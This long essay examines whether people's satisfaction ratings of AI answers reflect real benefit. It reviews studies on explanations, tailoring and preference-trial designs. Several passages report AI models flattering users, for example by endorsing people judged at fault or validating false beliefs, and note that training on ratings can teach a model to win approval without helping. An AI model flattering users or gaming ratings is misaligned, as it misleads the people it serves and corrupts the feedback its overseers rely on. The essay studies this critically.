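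At Harvard, too, the low ratings came from students who were new to the method, and the teacher had deliberately avoided persuading them of its value. *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019) reports that overall course evaluations rose when the university converted whole courses to active learning. Effort therefore seems to lower ratings mainly when it is unfamiliar and nobody has explained its purpose.

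Even among the medical students, the ratings were a poor guide to who had benefited. Students with above-average grades rated their learning 0.48 standard deviations higher in the active sessions, but their test scores rose by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the measured gain went to students with below-average grades. The school could correctly have concluded from the ratings that the new sessions were better, but not that they had helped everyone.

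AI explanations can similarly make people feel they have understood. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. For each puzzle, people first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw it explained with either a written rationale or a heat map of the picture. They could change their answer at each stage.

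| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation made them slightly more confident but did not improve their accuracy. With 27 people, the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy from the explanations. But people had money at stake in their answers, so they had a reason to avoid being misled.

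### Agreement mistaken for good advice

An answer can also please people by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models do this. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models still endorsed the person's actions in 51% of cases, on average.

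Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had instructed either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. These are the differences that endorsement made in the first and third experiments, on seven-point scales:

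| Participants' ratings | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeable replies more, and often described the models behind them as "objective" or "fair". The replies affected behaviour too. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

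The researchers also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like, but this made no significant difference to how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A user who chooses a less warm tone may therefore still get the same flattering verdict. In another variation, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. People rated the same words higher when they believed this, but the words influenced them no more. Ratings therefore rose with a feature that had no effect on people's judgement, and they did not reveal the effect of flattery.

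The experiments do not show how often agreement is harmful. Nobody can say who was right in the participants' real conflicts, and an apology is not always owed. The imagined quarrels are stronger evidence on this point because the forum had agreed that the person was at fault, and endorsement had its largest effects in those cases. Nobody checked whether people later made up with anyone. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite.

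Agreeing with users is a kind of tailoring, since it fits the answer to their opinions. If two sisters who have fallen out both consult an assistant that tends to agree, it may tell each that she was right, and each may give it five stars. Training on such ratings can then strengthen the tendency to agree, as seems to have happened with the models that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM ratings.

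A 2026 study by Anthropic looked for more serious versions of this problem in real conversations with Claude. The researchers had a model classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential for "disempowerment", meaning that Claude might be giving the user less accurate beliefs, displacing the user's values, or scripting actions the user would not otherwise have taken. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might be distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300, usually because Claude validated what the user already believed.

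Among conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

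This pattern fits the idea that approval fades once people experience the consequences. Sending a bad message soon brings an angry reply, but people who come to believe in a conspiracy may never learn that it was false. Part of the reversal, though, comes from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions from users' expressed regret, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The people who rate conversations are also unusual, and the classifier was used to assess the potential for harm rather than actual harm. The study therefore shows that some worrying conversations get good ratings, but it can't show how much damage they do.

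Behaviour that users rate favourably also doesn't automatically carry over into a finished model. Anthropic's researchers tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among 32 possible answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much, so developers can evidently counteract some of what users' raw ratings would encourage.

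### When a rating can stand in for a result

A thumbs-up is quicker to collect than a test of whether somebody understands mortgages, so it is tempting to measure satisfaction instead of understanding. Medical researchers face the same temptation, and they call an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters a *surrogate*. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the beats, but when a large trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, the patients taking them died more than twice as often.

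In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that rules out such surprises. Applied to tailoring, it requires that once we know how satisfied a person is, knowing which version of the answers they received tells us nothing more about their outcome. In symbols, this is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the outcome, S is satisfaction, Z is the version the person received (tailored or untailored), and the vertical bar means "given". Satisfaction must also be related to the outcome, or knowing it would be no help. If the condition holds, any effect of tailoring on the outcome will show up in satisfaction.

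A correlation between satisfaction and the outcome is not enough, as some invented test scores show:

| | Untailored answers | Tailored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied people | 50%, averaging 70 | 80%, averaging 67 |
| Other people | 50%, averaging 60 | 20%, averaging 57 |
| Everybody | 65 | 65 |

The average score is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 without tailoring and 0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 57 = 65 with it, so tailoring has made no difference to how much people know on average. Yet satisfied people score ten points more than the others in both groups. A company that knew about this gap and saw satisfaction rise from 50% to 80% might expect average scores to rise by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

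That forecast would be right if Prentice's condition held. Satisfied people would still average 70 and the others 60, and with 80% satisfied, the overall average would be 68. In the example, satisfied people average 70 with untailored answers but 67 with tailored ones, so the version still matters after we know that somebody is satisfied. The full calculation is

change in average outcome = (change in share satisfied × gap between satisfied and other people) + change at a given level of satisfaction

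which here is 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0. The company's forecast leaves out the second term, and satisfaction ratings alone can't supply it.

The average score of satisfied people can be three points lower with tailoring even if tailoring lowered nobody's score. Suppose that without tailoring, 50 of 100 people are satisfied and average 70, while the other 50 are dissatisfied and average 60. Tailoring then satisfies 30 of the dissatisfied people without teaching them anything, so everyone's score stays the same. If those 30 average 62, the average of the satisfied group falls from 70 to 67 when they join it, and the average of the dissatisfied group falls from 60 to 57 when they leave.

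The same figures have a second possible explanation. Satisfaction might itself help people learn, perhaps because satisfied people read to the end, while the tailored answers leave out something worth three points to everyone. In that case, the company should keep the tailoring and restore the missing material. Under the first explanation, tailoring is pleasant and harmless but doesn't affect learning. The company would need more evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

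Both psychological mechanisms violate Prentice's condition. If a lecturer's smooth delivery raises satisfaction without raising knowledge, a satisfied student from the lecture will tend to know less than an equally satisfied student from the active class. Similarly, if flattery makes people more satisfied with advice without making the advice more useful, someone who was flattered will tend to benefit less than an equally satisfied person who wasn't.

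Whether the condition holds also depends on which answers are being compared. Ratings might be a good surrogate when only one of two answers contains an obvious mistake, but a bad one when the answers differ in how flattering they are. To check the condition, a company has to measure the outcome in at least one experiment, and a small experiment may fail to detect a violation. Even a surrogate that has passed such a test may stop working once developers train a model to raise it, because the model can learn ways to earn approval that weren't present during the test.

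### Ratings in teaching, medicine and software

Other fields have had longer to compare approval with results. Universities often judge teachers by student evaluations, but in 2017 Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez found that students did not learn significantly more from more highly rated teachers. They reanalysed a well-known 1981 meta-analysis that had seemed to justify the practice, and added later studies. The 1981 meta-analysis pooled courses in which several teachers taught different sections that took the same exam, and found a correlation of about 0.43 between teachers' ratings and their students' exam results. The 2017 reanalysis found that small studies had inflated this correlation.

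An average near zero can hide relationships that run in opposite directions. Scott Carrell and James West (2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random and gives them common exams. Teachers with better evaluations tended to have students who did better in the introductory course but worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Carrell and West suggest that students rewarded teachers who helped them get a good grade and penalised those who taught them the subject more deeply.

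The exam at the end of the introductory course was therefore also an imperfect surrogate. It measured some of what students knew, but some teachers' students scored well on it and later fell behind. The same could happen with a comprehension test that people take a minute after reading an AI's answer.

The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2012) followed about 52,000 American adults and found that the most satisfied patients spent more on health care, were more likely to be admitted to hospital and had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied, after adjusting for initial health. Satisfaction may not have caused these differences, because seriously ill people may see more of their doctors and be more grateful to them, and adjusting for health rarely removes the effect of illness completely. Cathal Doyle and colleagues (2013), however, reviewed 55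 studies and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care.

These results may conflict partly because satisfaction and experience are different measures. A patient can report accurately whether a nurse explained how to take a medicine, but few patients can tell whether it was the right medicine. In a 2006 study by John Chang and colleagues of 236 older patients, those who reported better communication rated their care higher overall, but these ratings were unrelated to the technical quality of the care, which the researchers judged partly from medical records.

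Kasper Hornbæk and Effie Law (2007) pooled the raw data of 73 software usability studies and found a correlation of only about 0.16 between satisfaction and effectiveness, such as making few errors, and about 0.20 between satisfaction and efficiency, such as finishing quickly. An earlier analysis by Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy (1994) seems more encouraging, since about three-quarters of the time people preferred the design they performed better with.

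Both findings can be true because one compares individual users and the other compares designs. A correlation among individuals shows whether satisfied users perform better, while a comparison of average scores shows whether the more popular design is also the better one. Random differences between individuals can weaken the correlation without affecting the comparison of designs, because they cancel out in a large average. The opposite can also happen, as in the invented scores, where satisfied individuals did better but the more satisfying version did not. A company choosing between tailored and untailored answers needs to compare the versions. Nielsen and Levy's figure also implies that the more popular design is the worse one about one time in four, and those may be the cases where a design is easier to like for reasons unrelated to its use.

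### AI explanations that people rated and used

A few studies of AI explanations have measured both approval and performance. None tailored the explanations, but they show how well ratings reflect the difference when one version is known to be better.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then took a test of ten more. During practice, one group got useful explanations, such as advice that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to increase their monthly payments. A second group got empty explanations, which stated only that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. A third group got none.

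On the test, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but people were equally satisfied with the AI after either kind. They rated the useful explanations somewhat higher for helping them understand, though this difference could have been due to chance.

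Individuals' ratings did partly track their test performance, and ratings of the task tracked it better than ratings of the AI did. People who agreed that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.39 with error size). The correlation was −0.32 for ratings of how much the explanations had helped and only −0.07 for enjoying the AI and being satisfied with it.

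These people judged their preparation fairly well because they answered the survey after the test, which had shown them the size of their error on every choice. But they did not know how they would have done with a different explanation, so even the better questions did not reliably separate useful explanations from empty ones. Much as in the invented example, the more satisfied people performed better, but satisfaction was little help in choosing between versions.

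Ratings can also identify the best version. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone saw an answer from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten because the researchers had chosen the questions that way. One group saw nothing else, and the others saw one of three kinds of support:

| Support added to the AI's answer | Correct answers | Felt they understood (1–5) | Clarity (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
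|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's explanation | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |

People who saw only the answer got 48.5% right. The AI's explanations ranked first on accuracy and on every rating, so a company that chose by ratings would have chosen correctly. Ratings of how well people felt they understood also matched accuracy in ranking the expert's explanations above the probabilities, but trust ratings reversed that order. With 20 people in each group, the order of those two may be luck, but the lead of the AI's explanations is too large to dismiss.

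Ratings may have tracked benefit here because readers could check the explanations. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a clear explanation lets the reader test each step against the text. People who read the AI's explanations corrected its wrong answers 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues did not directly test whether being able to check the explanations made the difference. Even on the logic questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

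When people can't check an answer, a convincing explanation may make them more likely to accept it whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half of the answers were correct. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

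In a study by Palod and colleagues, people rated the AI's full reasoning and summaries of it least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. Yet no group judged more answers correctly than the people who saw the full reasoning (60.4%), which is a reason not to rely on perceived helpfulness. People who saw two-sided explanations did equally well, so the paper goes too far in concluding that only those explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong. With 25 people in each group, the advantage over seeing no explanation (53.8%) could also be chance.

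Some developers avoid the cost of asking people by having AI models rate explanations instead. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), AI judges preferred explanations written by language models to hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. The researchers then used some of the model-written explanations to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. These explanations gave people no advantage over studying examples on their own, though short explanations by experts did help learners who started out stronger. The judges had marked the older templates down for lacking context and depth, but the extra detail in the model-written explanations may have been more than learners could use.

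### Which ratings deserve more trust

A rating is more trustworthy when people give it after using an answer, if using it would have exposed a mistake. The Social Security participants knew how well they had been prepared because they had seen their errors on the test. A delay without such feedback helps less. People who adopt a false belief can still approve of the conversation that led them to it, and Carrell and West's students rated their teachers before taking the advanced courses that could reveal what they had missed. Waiting does help when novelty inflates ratings, since the appeal of Llama's warmer versions had faded considerably by the twentieth conversation.

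How well ratings track benefit also depends on the question. "Did this prepare you for the test?" is about something people have experienced, while "Did you enjoy the AI?" is about the AI's manner. Questions about particular events, such as whether a nurse explained a medicine, may be better still, because people can answer them from memory without judging the quality of the advice. But a better question can't make up for knowledge that people lack. In the Social Security experiment, even people's answers to the specific questions did not reliably distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

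Whether a higher rating reflects greater benefit probably depends mostly on how the two versions of a response differ. If they are about equally smooth and agreeable, and readers can check their content, the higher-rated one has a good chance of being more useful. If one is shorter, warmer or more inclined to take the user's side, a higher rating for it is weak evidence of anything beyond its appeal. These are among the changes people most often ask for when they personalise an assistant.

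The mortgage shopper's instant thumbs-up for a shorter answer is therefore one of the less informative ratings he could give about whether it helped him. He could give a better one after meeting a lender, if someone asked him whether the answers had prepared him for the lender's questions and whether anything about the payments had surprised him. His thumbs-up is still good evidence that the answers were as brief as he wanted, because nobody knows that better than he does.

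## Which experimental designs separate satisfaction from benefit?

An experiment with many mortgage shoppers could show whether brief answers help people understand mortgages, which one shopper's thumbs-up can't. The researchers would need a rating and a test score from each shopper to see whether a change that raises one also raises the other. They would also have to decide who gets which answers, which is harder because a careless comparison leaves several possible explanations for any difference in results.

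### Record the preference, then randomise the style

Comparing users who have typed "be brief" into their settings with users who haven't doesn't show whether brief responses help people learn. The first group may do better on a test because more of them already knew the subject. Testing the same people before and after they type the instruction doesn't show this either, because they may have learned about the subject anyway. People shopping for a mortgage, for example, learn about mortgages as they shop.

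Random assignment removes both explanations, as in a fair test of learning styles. Researchers ask everyone whether they want brief or detailed answers, then flip a coin to decide which kind each person gets. Among people who asked for brief answers, those who got them differ from those who got detailed ones only by chance and in the answers they read.

Researchers have to ask people what they prefer before showing them a response, because their answers may depend on what they have just read. Someone who has struggled through six paragraphs may report that they always preferred short answers. But asking first also reminds people of what they want shortly before random assignment denies it to some of them. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, suggest a "washout" period to address this reminder effect. In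 their experiment, 3,023 Americans said early in a survey which of four television programmes they would choose to watch, then answered unrelated questions before seeing a clip.

*A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* describes a common design that gives people the treatment they want if they have a preference and randomises only the rest. This makes recruitment easier, but as Knox and colleagues point out, it measures a treatment's effect only among people with little or no preference. Testing tailoring therefore requires randomising people who have preferences.

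### Compared with what alternative?

Researchers also need to choose carefully what they compare tailored answers with, because an easy comparison can make almost any tailoring look good. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* found that tailored messages led to significantly more exercise in all six studies that compared them with no message or a message about something else, but in only one of the six that compared them with a generic message about exercise.

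Comparing people who got their preferred style with people who got the opposite can also overstate the benefit of tailoring, because mismatched answers may do harm. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that compared tailored messages with both generic and mismatched ones. In each, about 650 Americans read six short appeals from cancer charities and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Tailored appeals suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, while mismatched appeals suited a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

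In the first experiment, people gave more to matched appeals than to mismatched ones, but not significantly more than to generic ones. Without the generic appeals, the whole difference could have been mistaken for a benefit of matching, when it came at least partly from the harm of mismatching. In the second experiment, matched appeals did receive more than generic ones, at 13.7% of the bonus each compared with 11.1%. Giving more money isn't necessarily a benefit to the giver, but a study that measured test scores would need a generic comparison for the same reason.

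The fairest comparison is between tailored answers and the best single style, since a company could give that style to everyone without asking about their preferences. Researchers could find this style by testing several on one group of people, then compare it with tailored answers on a new group. If they used the same people for both steps, luck would make the chosen style look better than it is. A product's default style is a poor substitute, because nobody may have checked whether another style teaches people more.

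Even if tailored answers beat the best single style, they may be better for any reader, as the personalised podcasts may have been. A donor control tests this by giving some people an answer tailored to somebody else. In their experiment on sentence order, Munduku and Negre assigned each participant's profile to exactly one other participant as the donor profile, so the matched and donor conditions drew on the same set of orders and neither could have had better orders overall.

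A study with a donor control still needs a comparison with the best single style, because one good answer might work as well for everybody as tailored ones. The choice of donor also affects how large the mismatch is. Caffier and colleagues' mismatched appeals suited a nearly opposite person, so the mismatch was larger than it would have been with a random stranger as the donor. With stated preferences, a random stranger may provide too little mismatch, because they may well have made the same request.

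Finally, researchers need to isolate the effect of each change they make. Rahman and colleagues, for example, varied style and personal context separately. A request to "be brief and use diagrams" also combines two changes, so researchers could vary them independently, giving four kinds of answer. If following the mortgage shopper's request helps, this would show whether the benefit came from the diagrams, the brevity or the two together.

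### Believing that an answer is tailored

People may try harder, or feel better served, because they think an answer was made for them. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this kind of belief with a machine that did nothing useful. In their main experiment, 85 healthy adults took fake genetic and skin tests. The experimenter told some of them that she had adjusted the machine to their results, and the others that it generally worked well. An assistant who didn't know which group each person was in then applied painful heat to their forearms, with the machine sometimes on and sometimes off.

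Both groups felt the same heat, but people who thought the machine was personalised reported 11% less pain intensity with it on, compared with 3% less in the other group. The researchers gave both groups explanations of similar length (280 and 298 words), so a longer conversation doesn't explain the difference. But participants rated their own pain, so this is better evidence about ratings than about what a test would measure. Belief may also affect test scores, as it seems to have done when Moser and Zumbach gave students invented learning styles.

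*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a way to measure both satisfaction and benefit with software. Participants solved word puzzles in an ordinary condition and in one where they were told that an AI was adapting to their physiology. The researchers recorded both how well participants thought they had done and how well they actually did. If the description had raised only participants' ratings of their own performance, it would have improved satisfaction without improving performance.

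Researchers can separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of believing that answers are tailored by varying both. Half of the participants get answers tailored to them, and half get answers tailored to someone else. Within each half, researchers tell some people that the answers were tailored to them and tell the others that everybody gets the same ones. People who get someone else's answers but are told the answers were tailored to them receive sham tailoring. Comparing the two kinds of answers among people who were told the same thing measures the effect of tailoring. Comparing what people were told among those who got the same kind of answer measures the effect of belief.

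Researchers can't remove participants' belief that an assistant is tailored to them just by not mentioning tailoring. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, randomly gave 331 people a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant for a marketing task. About 90% of those with either personalised version thought it was tailored to their preferences, but so did 72.4% of those with the generic one. Participants with the fully personalised assistant produced better campaigns and trusted it more. Because they were also more likely to think it was tailored, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of personal information from the effect of believing the assistant was tailored. Kelley and colleagues checked whether trust explained the better campaigns and found no evidence that it did.

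Sham tailoring is harder to use with explicit requests. Someone who asked for four lines and gets six paragraphs will not believe the answer was tailored to them. Researchers can hide a mismatch in sentence order or choice of examples, but not in length. For length, they can vary only the explanation they give. Everyone who asked for brief answers would get them, but half would be told that the answers were brief because they had asked, and the other half that everyone's answers were brief.

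### Letting some people choose

People may not choose the style they say they prefer, and researchers who assign everyone a style never find out. The doubly randomised preference trial, which Gerta Rücker proposed in 1989, solves this by letting some people choose. Participants are randomly assigned either to choose a style or to be given one, and those in the second group are then randomly assigned a style. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* (Barnow, Wing and Clark, 2017) describes the trial as having two groups with an assigned treatment and one with a choice.

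Suppose A is a brief answer with diagrams and B is a detailed answer without them. In the choice group, 60% of people choose A. These are invented average test scores:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the style | 70 | 66 |
| Chose the style | 72 | 68 |

With either style, people who chose it did two points better than people assigned to it. Choosing may have helped, but the whole difference could also arise because the people assigned to A include some who would have chosen B and may do worse with A. The researchers can't directly observe how those people do with A, but they can work it out.

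A coin flip decided who got to choose, so about 60% of the people assigned to A would also have chosen it. If they average 72, like those who did choose it, and m is the average of the other 40%, then

70 = 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × m

so m = (70 − 43.2) ÷ 0.4 = 67. People who prefer B would average 67 with A. The same reasoning gives the average n of people who prefer A but get B:

66 = 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × n

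so n = (66 − 27.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 64.7. The full set of averages is therefore:

| | With A | With B | Gain from own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose A (60%) | 72 | 64.7 | 7.3 |
| Would choose B (40%) | 67 | 68 | 1 |

Each group does best with the style it would choose, so this is a real crossover. How much matching is worth still depends on the alternative:

| What everybody gets | Average score | Advantage of matching |
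|---|---|---|
| The style they would choose | 70.4 | – |
| The style they would not choose | 65.6 | 4.8 |
| The style a random other person would choose | 68.4 | 2.0 |
| Style A | 70.0 | 0.4 |

The same trial could therefore be reported as showing a gain of 4.8 points or 0.4. A company deciding whether to offer a settings box needs the second figure, which is also the value of matching as defined for learning styles. It can be calculated without working out the hidden averages. The choice group averages 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 68 = 70.4, which is 0.4 more than the average of 70 among people assigned to A.

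The hidden averages help show who benefits, but they are sensitive to chance errors. If luck had raised the average of the people assigned to A from 70 to 71, the estimate for people who prefer B would rise from 67 to 69.5, and they would seem to do better with A, the style they rejected. Dividing by 0.4 makes every error two and a half times as large, and the errors grow further when fewer people prefer the style.

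Preference effects can be hard to estimate precisely. In *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017) reanalysed a trial that compared surgery with medical treatment for heavy menstrual bleeding, using outcomes from 227 women. Surgery lowered an average bleeding score by 12.1 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The estimated preference effect was 0.9, with a standard error of 6.6, which is too imprecise to tell us much about preference.

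Even a precise estimate of this "preference effect" can be large when following preferences would do harm. Walter and colleagues define the effect as half the sum of the two gains, which here is (7.3 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 4.2. In the invented classroom where learners who preferred words did better with pictures, the gains were 20 and −5, so the preference effect would be 7.5, even though matching lowered the class average by 2.5.

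### People who don't mind, and menus with more than two styles

Many people have no preference. In the bleeding trial, 90 of the 130 women offered a choice expressed no preference. The information sheet had invited them to speak up if they felt "strongly", which may have discouraged women with milder preferences. Rücker's original method assumed either that there were no undecided people or that preferences had no bearing on their results. Walter and colleagues show that these assumptions can bias the estimates, and suggest randomly assigning undecided people in the choice group to a treatment. Researchers can then measure how undecided people do with each treatment and subtract their share before working out the hidden averages.

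If a settings page offers more than two styles, say A, B and C, the people assigned to A are a mixture of those who would choose each one. The researchers know the average outcome under A for the whole mixture and for people who choose A. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, the averages for people who would choose B and for people who would choose C. Knox and colleagues show that the design can then give only a range for each unknown average. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that people who say they prefer a style would do as well with each alternative, on average, as people who actually choose it.

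The main comparison still works with any number of styles on the menu. Subtracting the average under the best assigned style from the choice group's average shows whether a menu beats a single good default.

### Does choosing help by itself?

Calculating the hidden averages requires assuming that people learn as much from a style they were given as from the same style when they chose it. This may be false, because people who choose may feel more responsible for doing well, while people who miss out may be disappointed and try less.

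A small effect of choosing would be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose choosing adds one point to everybody's score, whichever style they pick. Without that point, people who prefer A would average 71 with A, and people who prefer B would average 67 with B. The hidden average for people who prefer B but get A becomes (70 − 0.6 × 71) ÷ 0.4 = 68.5, so they would be better off with A. Giving people their preferred style without letting them choose would then produce an average of 69.4, which is 0.6 points worse than giving everybody A.

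A menu would still beat the single style by 0.4 points, because its users would benefit from choosing. But an assistant that guessed each user's preference and followed it without telling them would leave users slightly worse off. Whether the assumption holds therefore matters most to companies that infer preferences instead of asking about them.

Measuring objective results doesn't avoid the problem. *Taking a chance* describes a weight-loss trial in which preferences affected weight, cholesterol, glucose and insulin levels. Comparing people who choose a treatment with people randomly assigned to it, as *Examining the influence of treatment preferences on attrition, adherence and outcomes* proposes, isn't enough either. In the invented trial, that comparison gives 72 against 70, even though the calculation assumed that choosing had no effect.

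Knox and colleagues' design allows a better test because everyone states a preference before the first randomization. Some people who say they prefer A will be randomly assigned to A. If choosing has no effect, and if people who say they prefer A resemble those who go on to choose it, then those who preferred A and were assigned to it should score the same on average as those who chose it. A clear difference would show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

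Researchers could also test the effect of choice itself. Every participant would pick a style and get it, but half would be told that the assistant was following their choice, and half that the software had set the style. Because the two groups would contain similar people reading similar answers, any difference in their scores would come from being told that their choice had been followed.

Researchers can prevent disappointment more easily than they can measure it. *Likelihood based inferences for trials incorporating participant's treatment choice* (Chahine and Aban, 2024) describes Women Take PRIDE, a trial of two versions of a course for older women with heart disease. One version met weekly in groups, and women did the other alone. The researchers decided who could choose a version before they contacted anyone, and they didn't tell the women who could choose about those who couldn't,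 or the reverse. Women without a choice could still dislike their version, but they didn't know that others had been allowed to pick.

People may also leave if they don't like their assignment. In the bleeding trial, 41 women in the randomly assigned group refused to take part after entering the study, compared with five in the choice group. If the women who felt most strongly left, the remaining groups were no longer comparable, even if the randomization was fair.

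### Giving the same person both styles

A crossover experiment gives each person both styles, one after the other. (It is unrelated to a crossover interaction.) Comparing each person with themselves removes differences between people, such as how much they already know about money. But a person who has learned how a fixed rate ends can't unlearn it before trying the second style, so researchers need a different topic for each style. They also need to vary which topic and which style comes first. Otherwise practice can favour the later style, as it may have in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

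Varying the order of the two styles spreads the benefit of practice evenly, but it doesn't remove carry-over, which is the effect of one style on how people do with the next. Suppose people average 73 with detailed answers and 70 with brief ones, and a detailed answer about one topic also teaches them something worth two points on the next. Half of the people start with detailed answers and score 73, then 72 with brief ones. The other half start with brief answers and score 70, then 73 with detailed ones. Detailed answers therefore average 73 and brief ones 71, so the measured difference is two points when the true one is three. Comparing scores on only the first topic gives the correct difference, but it discards half the data and loses the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

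Carry-over can affect ratings too, since six paragraphs may feel longer to someone who has just read four lines. Munduku and Negre used 16 schedules to distribute their four sentence orders across topics and positions, but didn't balance every sequence. The carry-over is probably small in an experiment on sentence order, but with an assistant that teaches somebody for an hour, it could be larger than the effect the researchers want to measure.

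Some effects may also build up too slowly for a crossover to detect. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested messages encouraging people to exercise, some of which a language model had matched to their personalities. People did not rate individual matched messages higher than the unmatched ones they received. But people who had received more matched messages differed in their overall view of the system. Switching people between styles would blur an effect like that, so studying effects over months of use requires separate groups that each keep one style.

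### Testing custom instructions in a real product

A company with millions of users could measure the effects of custom instructions in everyday use, where people are free to stop reading. The least intrusive way is to randomise an invitation. Some users who have never written instructions would see a prompt to write them, and others wouldn't. All would keep control of their settings, and the company would later offer everyone the same short test on something they had been asking about.

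Many of the people invited to write instructions will ignore the prompt, and comparing those who wrote them with those who didn't can be misleading. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with 885 college students training as tutors on an online platform, where a language model could comment on their written answers. For each lesson, the researchers randomly decided whether to offer a student these comments. Judging by the counts for each lesson, students used the comments about a third of the time when they were offered.

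In a lesson on reacting to pupils' errors, students who were never offered the comments scored 73% on the test, compared with 64% for those who used them and 56% for those who declined them. Comparing only the last two groups would make the comments look useful. The offer may not have caused the lower scores, because the researchers offered comments to everyone in some lessons for a time, so the groups weren't fully comparable. In the other six lessons, the differences between students with and without the offer were mostly small and mostly favoured having it. The company running the platform would have learned little from users' ratings, since those who rated the comments overwhelmingly called them helpful.

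The solution is to compare everyone who got the invitation with everyone who didn't. This measures the effect of offering custom instructions, but it understates the effect of using them. Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials*, explain how researchers can correct for people who don't follow their assignment without introducing the bias that comes from comparing users with non-users. In its simplest form the correction is

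effect of use = difference in average score ÷ difference in share using instructions

If 40% of the invited people write instructions, compared with 10% of the others, and the invited group scores 0.6 points higher, the estimated effect of writing instructions is 0.6 ÷ (0.4 − 0.1) = 2 points. This estimate applies only to people who wrote instructions because of the invitation. It assumes that the invitation didn't help in some other way, such as by reminding people to use the assistant.

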